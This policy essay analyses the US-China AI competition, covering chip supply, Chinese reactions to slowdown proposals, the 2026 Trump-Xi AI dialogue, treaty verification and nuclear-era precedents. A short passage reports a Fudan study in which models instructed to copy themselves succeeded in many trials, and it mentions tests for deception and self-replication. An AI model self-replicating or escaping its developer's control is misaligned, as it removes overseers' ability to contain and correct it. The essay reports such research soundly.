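Chips are China's main weakness in AI, but it has considerable strengths elsewhere. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the US. It keeps at least 80 per cent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15 per cent. China also produces far more graduates in science and engineering, and its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's. Chhabra works for Anthropic and was arguing for tighter controls, and that argument is stronger if China lacks only chips, though few people dispute that China can build power stations quickly.

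Cheap power lets a company make up for inferior chips by using more of them and paying for the extra electricity, as Huawei does in its large systems. But power cannot replace chips that nobody has made. Electricity could matter more as a limit on the US, but even if American companies had only enough to run half their new chips, a 25-fold advantage would still be more than 12-fold.

Engineers help in ways that are harder to measure, by writing software that gets more out of weak hardware and finding more efficient ways to train models. China's manufacturing experience should help it put AI into factories and robots, which is closer to what Beijing has planned than a race for the most advanced model.

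China's private technology companies invest far less than American ones. McGuire argues that the main reason is the lack of chips, because Chinese companies have no use for huge data centres they cannot fill. Some evidence supports this. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia, where the chips were available. With more chips, China could probably find more money, though perhaps not enough to match the American companies' revenues.

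### Three paths to 2030

**China could fall further behind.** This would happen if Washington enforced the November rule, stopped most smuggling and distillation, and kept China from buying better machines. Chinese laboratories would then depend on Chinese chips, for which memory is scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. China would still have reason to keep competing, because it would have a large home market and a government that wanted Chinese chips in it.

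**China could keep following closely.** Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes this as Beijing's actual plan, which some observers call "fast follow". China would take about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it would use smuggled chips and American advances to keep its models one or two years behind America's instead of four or five, and try to get ahead in applications. The plan requires a continuing source of foreign chips or methods. Chinese companies have found one after each round of controls so far, first buying weaker chips that were still legal, then smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Washington might also loosen the controls. The US-China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero notes that China's dominance of rare earth supply gives it a strong bargaining position.

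**Catching up would require much more to go right.** Huawei's main hope is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on another to fit more transistors into the same area. It is using the technique first in phone chips and plans to bring it to AI chips in 2030. A stack works only if both dies work. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of small phone dies work, so about half of two-die stacks do too. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of large AI dies would work, and about 1 per cent of stacks. Nvidia also expects to ship stacked chips, with denser transistors, two years before Huawei.

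More memory would not be enough for Huawei to match Nvidia's output either. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Chinese companies increase their production capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Some market forecasts suggest that China could become self-reliant in chips, but it could still remain far behind America. Bernstein expects Chinese production capacity to exceed domestic demand by 2028. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to have 86 per cent of a $67 billion home market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. These forecasts concern who will sell chips in China, and are little evidence of whether the chips will be good or numerous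 enough to match America's. The $67 billion is about a tenth of the $650 billion that, according to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone, though their spending also covers buildings and power.

China's models could still catch up by 2030 even if its chips did not. That might happen if extra compute stopped making models much better, or if the US sold China advanced chips in large numbers.

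| | Falling further behind | Following closely | Catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of compute | Chinese chips with scarce HBM | Chinese chips plus imports, smuggling or rental | Plentiful Chinese chips, later with stacked logic |
| Forecast | Models 12–24 months behind in 2028 (Anthropic's first scenario) | Models a few months behind in 2028 (Anthropic's second scenario), or one to two years behind (Astral Codex Ten) | No parity in chips by 2030, even in Epoch AI's optimistic case |
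| Signs in chips | CXMT misses its expected growth in HBM; Chinese tenants leave foreign data centres | Washington licenses Chinese tenants or resumes H200 sales; server imports to Malaysia stay high | SMIC makes large dies with few defects; LogicFolding reaches AI chips before 2030 |
| Signs in models | Longer waits between major Chinese releases | Chinese models match each American advance within a year | A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips |

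For the next two years, the most likely course is between the first two. China's supply of foreign memory is running out just as it loses access to rented chips, and CXMT cannot make up the difference before 2028. The gap between Chinese and American models should therefore grow, unless Washington grants many licences or Chinese companies find another way around the limits. Garcia Herrero suggests watching the price of renting AI chips, cancelled leases in Southeast Asia and whether American companies take over the space. The first real test of the November rule comes on 17 February 2027, when the 90 days run out for data centres that already serve Chinese companies.

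## Would China hold back if the US did, or if both agreed to?

No Chinese official has publicly offered to slow down if the US does, but the US has not asked China to. China could ignore a unilateral American slowdown and still accept an agreement in which each country slowed down in return for the other doing so.

There is little reason to expect China to hold back if the US did so without an agreement. None of Beijing's targets for AI depends on what the US does, and a country that is behind has the most to gain when the leader stops. China might still slow down involuntarily if its laboratories ran out of better American models to learn from. It is much harder to tell whether China would accept an agreement.

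### What Beijing said in September

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the foreign ministry gave the mildest of the Chinese replies. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He said "fear-mongering" and hostile rivalry would make it harder for countries to govern AI together. In the remarks Chinese media published, he did not say whether China would slow down or under what conditions.

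The commerce ministry was harsher. According to Stan, citing a report in the Global Times, it called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Two other Global Times articles that week, one by Chen and the other Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), quote Guo but not the ministry, so there is less evidence for the ministry's reply than for his. Stan points out that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy.

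The most hostile reply was an editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid that does not formally speak for the government. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the editors called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI and exclude China from global governance. Even so, they treated loss of control as a real danger, saying that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

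The Chinese experts the paper quoted mostly objected to the terms. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages. The industry analyst Ma Jihua doubted that anyone would slow down, saying of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

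### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese advisers gave a fuller answer on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua University co-hosted. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the *South China Morning Post*'s account of the forum. Two days before the forum, Amodei and Altman had disclosed that their companies had slowed some internal work. No panelist is reported to have suggested that Chinese companies do the same.

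Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and that nobody should restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives.

Gong Ke, who runs an institute that studies China's AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than a few chief executives. He wanted regulators to treat AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and plenty of innovation. That comparison allows more restraint than it first suggests, because aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers and ground it when something goes wrong. In March 2019, China's aviation regulator was the first major one to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

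The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, was more worried. He warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. This is a serious problem for Gao's exception, because a rule that applies only to systems that can change their own objectives will fail if developers discover that ability too late.

### What the replies are worth

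The September replies are weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept a fair agreement, because nobody had offered it one. Amodei's call for a slowdown came with demands for tighter chip controls and a continued American lead. A Chinese government willing to accept equal limits would probably have denounced that proposal too.

The denunciation of Amodei's essay should barely change anyone's estimate of whether Beijing would accept an even-handed agreement. Suppose an observer initially put the chance of acceptance at 30 per cent, and that a willing government would have denounced the essay with a probability of 90 per cent and an unwilling one with a probability of 99 per cent. After the denunciation, the observer's estimate should fall to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99), or about 28 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both kinds of government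 would have responded in much the same way.

Gao's remarks deserve more weight. He objected to restricting development in general, and that objection would still apply if Washington dropped its chip controls. He is an adviser and cannot commit the government, and advisers at a public forum have reason to stay close to official policy. But his position matches the emphasis on adoption in Beijing's plans, and it suggests that a general limit on the pace of AI would meet resistance even if it applied equally to both countries. His exception suggests that a ban on a narrow class of dangerous systems might meet less resistance.

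Both sides also have reasons to misrepresent what they would accept. Beijing gains from looking like the reasonable party to countries that want access to AI, and American opponents of regulation gain from describing China as unwilling to compromise. A private offer with specific terms would reveal more than further public statements.

### Has Beijing restrained other technologies?

China has held back useful technologies several times, usually for political control or after a scandal, though some American advocates assume it never would.

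China's rules on AI services are the closest precedent. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They must test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights. The list does not include a model escaping its developer's control, though the standard mentions self-replicating AI elsewhere as a long-term concern.

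These rules show that Beijing can hold back a product that companies are eager to release. But they apply to public services and exempt research and internal use, which most worry the American laboratories. Beijing also softened the rules to help the industry. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, while the final version calls only for effective measures to improve the data.

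The crackdown on internet companies, which began in late 2020, showed how much economic damage Beijing would tolerate. Regulators halted Ant Group's share sale, worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. They later banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects and generally limited children to three hours of online games a week. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value. Officials eased the campaign in 2022 as the economy weakened. The campaign mainly targeted lending, shopping, tutoring and games, while the government encouraged investment in chips. The episode is good evidence that Beijing can control its companies, but it provides little evidence about whether Beijing would restrain a technology it considers strategic.

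The government's ban on bitcoin mining, in which people run computers to earn new coins, shows the limits of that control. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had 46 per cent of the world's mining power in April 2021. After Beijing ordered miners to stop, the estimate fell to zero in July, but by September it was back to 22 per cent, apparently because many miners had gone underground. Some had probably been hiding their location all along. Miners hid a great deal of computing from the government, although they could spread it across small sites, which would be harder for a company training a frontier model.

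People often cite China's response to gene-edited babies as a sign that it can respect an international norm. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Chinese researchers were among those who condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. The legislature then made implanting edited human embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

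That ban was narrow, and Chinese scientists went on using gene editing in crops, animals and adult patients. The state gave up little, since edited babies offered no obvious military or economic advantage. An agreement to ban only AI systems that change their own objectives would be similarly narrow, but Beijing could be giving up much more if such systems turned out to be the most powerful ones. He Jiankui had broken existing Chinese guidelines, and the authorities acted only after he became famous, whereas with AI it might be too late to act after a violation.

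### Do Chinese experts take the same risks seriously?

An agreement to slow down would be easier to reach if Chinese researchers shared American laboratories' fears, and some do. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A companion study tested models for abilities such as hacking, deception, self-replication and unsupervised AI research. No model crossed a red line, but several crossed yellow ones.

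Researchers at Fudan University reported more alarming results in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (Pan and colleagues, 2024). They gave two open-weight models tools and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. The researchers had set up a favourable environment, so the models might not have been able to escape from a well-protected laboratory. But the study shows that Chinese scientists were looking for the same dangers as their Western counterparts.

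Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but few had published safety test results by the following year. In September 2025, China's technical committee on cybersecurity standards added loss of control as a risk in its AI governance framework. As far as public documents show, however, no Chinese law prohibits a laboratory from training a model on the grounds that it might become too capable.

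Because of this research, China has people who could negotiate technical limits and understand their purpose. The research is weaker evidence of what China's leaders would choose if safety conflicted with catching up.

### What did Trump and Xi agree?

The US and China agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington a valuable view of Chinese advances and weaknesses. That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but also a reason for Chinese officials to say little.

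On 20 September Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The two sides left chip controls out of the AI talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American and Chinese diplomats had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Placing the talks under the trade consultations gives senior officials a regular place to meet, but it also means that tariff disputes could disrupt work on AI safety.

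At the September summit, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They would hold the next exchange by November and create a channel for reporting incidents.

China's account matches all of this except the name for the technology. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reports a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November and an incident channel, but calls the technology artificial intelligence throughout. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the foreign ministry's statement as a single page with few details. Neither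 published account mentions a limit on training, a slowdown or inspections.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But each government would decide for itself what to report. As late as 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

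Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to a Xinhua report (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump spoke of cooperating on "super intelligence" but warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

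The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains Xi's general remark about human control but no military commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work.

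The promise won't slow AI development even if both sides keep it. An army can keep a human in charge of every strike and still develop better models as fast as it can. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved.

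Neither government appears to have published results from a separate November round of the AI dialogue. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How could each side check the other?

A treaty that limited frontier training would need verification, and most proposals rely on the fact that training needs a lot of chips. The number of chips in a training run is roughly

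n = C ÷ (r × t),

where C is the total number of calculations, r is how many useful calculations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Take a run of 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second in training, so a run of 100 days would need about 290,000 of them. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 400 megawatts, as much as a third of a million American homes.

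**Chip counts** would start at the factories. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or their memory, so inspectors could record each chip as it was made and follow it to its owner. They could later visit data centres and check a sample of serial numbers. Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The low figure would be just enough for one run of this size, and the high figure enough for five. Without knowing the true number, inspectors could not rule out a secret project.

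**Data-centre inspections** could find some of these chips. Satellites can spot large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity records can show unusual demand. A cheat could respond by spreading the work over 40 sites, each with about 7,000 chips and drawing some 10 megawatts, like many ordinary data centres. China already has many half-empty data centres. Splitting a training run makes it slower and harder to manage, but methods are improving. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that eight groups of chips could train a small language model together while communicating 500 times less than usual.

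**Monitoring of training runs** would check what the known chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of each declared run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, compare them with the records, and rerun short stretches of the training to confirm the records were genuine.

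Sampling makes this surprisingly efficient. If an undeclared run used a fraction f of the registered chips, and inspectors checked m chips at random, their chance of finding at least one that had taken part would be

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

A run on 290,000 of China's roughly two million H100-equivalents would use about 14.5 per cent of them, and inspectors who checked only 20 chips would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it. For a run on 1 per cent of the chips, they would need to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that the fingerprints are reliable and every chip is on the register. Inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about, so a good register matters more than a large number of inspections.

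Training is also only part of frontier development. A laboratory can improve a finished model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successes, and much of that work looks like serving ordinary customers. A few researchers with a modest number of chips might find a more efficient method. If efficiency tripled every year, the run that needed 290,000 chips would need about 97,000 after one year and 32,000 after two, so the treaty's limit would have to fall just as fast. Monitoring would also miss the theft of a finished model.

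*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends overlapping checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The checks include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached from outside, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these checks. But much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not faced a determined attempt to fool it, so a treaty signed in early 2027 would have to begin with cruder methods.

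| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss | What a country would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Large diversions from known factories | Chips smuggled or stockpiled earlier | Factory output, buyers and existing stocks |
| Satellites and power records | Very large sites | Runs split among ordinary data centres | Electricity use, and little else that rivals can't already see |
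| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips at known sites | Sites that inspectors do not know about | Layout, equipment and perhaps customers |
| Monitoring of training runs | Undeclared runs on registered chips | Unregistered chips, stolen models and more efficient methods | Training records, which may contain trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Projects that inspectors overlook | Small, loyal teams | Names and work of key staff |

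### What would each side have to reveal?

An honest chip count would require Chinese officials to disclose smuggled chips whose sale broke American law, and how many usable chips Huawei and SMIC can make. The US could use that information to close smuggling routes and tighten its export controls. China would have little reason to provide it while those controls remained in force, unless the US offered an amnesty for past smuggling or promised not to use the data for enforcement.

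The US would have to disclose more than China, because it has more chips. Its companies also fear losing trade secrets, and some of their data centres serve American military and intelligence agencies. If inspectors could not enter those sites, Beijing would suspect the US of running a secret project there. A full list of American data centres would also help anyone who wanted to sabotage them, a danger that Katzke and Futerman describe.

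Some methods could reduce these drawbacks. Inspectors can compare fingerprints without seeing the model itself, and they could repeat stretches of training on a sealed computer that both countries had examined. But each government would need to trust the equipment. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. Beijing would be unlikely to accept monitoring features in an American company's chips, and Washington would be just as suspicious of Huawei's. Both would more easily accept monitoring devices they designed together, but these would take time to build.

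Verification would have to find a secret project before it changed the balance of power, but could miss some hidden chips. China would start such a project several months behind, and American inspectors would have some extra time to find it while China caught up with existing US models. Chinese inspectors would not have that extra time, because an American laboratory that cheated would extend its lead from the first day. Beijing would therefore need at least as much proof of compliance as Washington, though American officials usually ask whether they could trust China to keep an agreement.

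## What happened when a great power held back a weapon in the past?

American leaders have had to decide several times whether to forgo a weapon that a rival might build anyway. For some of those decisions, historians can now compare those leaders' fears with the rival's records.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead.

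The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present still opposed an all-out effort, because a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs would mainly kill civilians. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the US to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway and attacked with it, the US could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting all countries to pledge not to develop it. A country that broke the pledge would have to test its bomb, and others could probably detect the test from abroad.

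President Truman overruled opponents of the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to McGeorge Bundy (1982), in the *New York Review of Books*, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers nodded, and he said that in that case the US had no choice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already persuaded him that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable and that American restraint would not prevent one. Today's advocates of competition make the same two claims about China.

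The Soviets had been studying the hydrogen bomb for years. Spies had reported on American work since 1945, and in March 1948 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them a detailed description of an American design. That June the Soviet government ordered its scientists to find out whether such a bomb was feasible, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996). But Soviet leaders put off deciding to build one until Truman announced his own decision. Soviet officials met within four days, and on 26 February the government ordered the bomb, according to Goncharov's companion article, *The Race Accelerates*. Truman's announcement clearly affected the timing, but the Soviets might have given the same order a few months later without it.

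Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, was sure that Stalin would have pursued it even if the United States had held back. He wrote in his memoirs that Moscow would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity and tried to exploit it. He also dismissed the idea of an agreement, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1949 and did not know Stalin's private thinking, but he knew the system well and had no reason to exaggerate its hostility to arms control.

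Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, accepted that the Soviets might have gone ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but argued that the US could have waited anyway. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he imagined the US holding back until August 1953, when the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. That bomb yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the 500-kiloton atomic bomb the US had tested the year before. The US actually took 33 months to go from Truman's decision to its first full hydrogen bomb test. If it had started in August 1953 and taken equally long, it would have tested in the spring of 1956, about five months after the Soviets tested theirs in November 1955. York thought better computers would probably have made the American programme faster. Either country would then have needed several years to build hydrogen bombs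 in quantity, and the US had more factories.

That was York's worst case. He thought the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because without the American tests they would not have known that a much better design existed. Goncharov's account supports him. After news of a huge American explosion in March 1954, Soviet scientists concluded that the Americans had found an effective design, ruled out the approaches that had failed, and worked out the principle within about two months. But they had been looking for such a design since 1952, so the delay might have been shorter than York expected.

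York put the chance that American restraint would have led to an agreement on the hydrogen bomb at well below 50 percent, but he claimed that the United States would have lost little by trying. Bundy found this argument technically convincing but politically unrealistic, since no president could have survived an apparent Soviet breakthrough after choosing to stay out of the race. He thought the real missed opportunity was a ban on thermonuclear tests, based on Fermi and Rabi's idea. Scientists could have continued their theoretical work, and neither side would have needed to let in inspectors. Nobody presented this option to Truman. The first American test, in November 1952, ended that chance. Oppenheimer and the science administrator Vannevar Bush had tried to postpone it.

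### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the US would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviets to do the same. According to Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), officials considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the US already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

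The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviets expanded their programme instead of closing it. From the early 1970s they hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make vaccines and other medical products. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which studied plague, smallpox and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious but had no proof, and the scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,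 defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for people who doubt that China would keep an agreement. The Soviets broke a treaty on an enormous scale for nearly two decades, and American restraint did not stop them. But it isn't clear that American restraint made the Soviet programme larger. The programme dated from the 1920s, and Soviet scientists had their own reasons to expand it, including new genetic engineering techniques. The US also lost little military strength by holding back, because it could still threaten nuclear retaliation.

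Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to tell Moscow, falsely, that the US programme was secretly continuing.

### Rivals that Washington overestimated

The US began building the atomic bomb mainly because it feared that Germany would get one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, so the fear was reasonable. But in early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. German scientists kept working on a small reactor, but it never sustained a chain reaction.

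British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get the bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. In November 1944 American investigators found German papers in Strasbourg that removed most of the doubt. The bomb project continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience when the German threat disappeared. The US dropped the bombs on Japan, which had only a small research effort. If the US had held back from the start, Germany would not have overtaken it, though nobody in Washington could have known that in 1942. Officials there could have known by late 1944, but by then the project no longer depended on the German threat.

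The "missile gap" began with the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The following year American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower resisted demands for a much larger build-up, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no sign of mass deployment. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

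Satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25 in September 1961. The Soviets probably had even fewer, perhaps four. The US was far ahead, so Eisenhower's restraint had been safe. Kennedy still built up a force that reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American superiority was one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the Soviets later built a large intercontinental force too.

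Washington sometimes underestimated its rivals' weapons as well as exaggerating them. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet biological programme, and the Soviet atomic bomb surprised most officials in 1949, even though, as York notes, it arrived about when scientists had predicted at the end of the war. Washington's mistakes were largest when it had little direct evidence.

### Limits that lasted for a while

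In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. For every 5 tons the US or Britain could keep, Japan could keep 3. The Japanese navy had wanted 3.5, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's messages and knew Japan would settle for less. Japan could not afford a shipbuilding race with the US, and in return for the limit, the US and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

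The treaty stopped the race in battleships, which take years to build and are almost impossible to hide. Navies then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan, the weaker power, accepted a lower ratio for 14 years, but many of its officers resented the inequality, which helped to end the treaty. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

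The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed the US and the Soviet Union two sites each, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's checks. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until the US withdrew in 2002.

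Moscow at first rejected limits on missile defences. When American officials proposed them in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defence was moral and attack was not. Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership that year urging it to accept the American offer, but failed to persuade it. The Soviets signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, after both countries had learned how expensive the defences were and how easily an attacker could overwhelm them with more warheads. A first refusal, like Beijing's in September 2026, may therefore not be final, though the Soviets changed their minds about a weapon that had turned out to be less useful than they had hoped.

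Moscow also tried restraint on its own, with mixed results. It announced a halt to nuclear tests in 1958, and all three nuclear powers had stopped by the end of the year. Khrushchev ended the moratorium in 1961 over Sakharov's objections, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2019) recounts that Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and said he would resume after the end of the year if the US did not join him. He extended the halt into 1987, but the US kept testing. A Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite weapons was more successful. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov* (1997), the physicist recalled that the Reagan administration made no matching promise, but the Democrats in Congress cut off the funding. American restraint could not work this way in China, where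 no independent legislature can overrule the leadership.

China accepted one important limit on its nuclear weapons while it was behind the US. It announced an end to nuclear testing in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. By then it had carried out about 45 tests, and the US more than 1,000. Before stopping, China finished a series of tests to modernise its warheads, and American officials have since questioned whether it has fully kept its word. It has also greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal, which the treaty does not forbid.

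### Which of these weapons does AI resemble?

| Limit | Could rivals check it? | Value of what they gave up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hydrogen bomb tests | Yes, from abroad | Very high | Nobody proposed it to Moscow |
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, in ports and shipyards | High | 14 years |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Hardly at all | Low for a nuclear power | Still in force; the Soviets broke it from the start |
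| Missile defences, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Doubtful | 30 years |

How easily rivals could check on each other seems to have mattered most. They could count battleships and photograph radars, but a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. Frontier AI is somewhere in between, since its largest data centres are easy to see but also serve ordinary customers. It has no equivalent of a nuclear test, from which the whole world would learn that a laboratory had succeeded.

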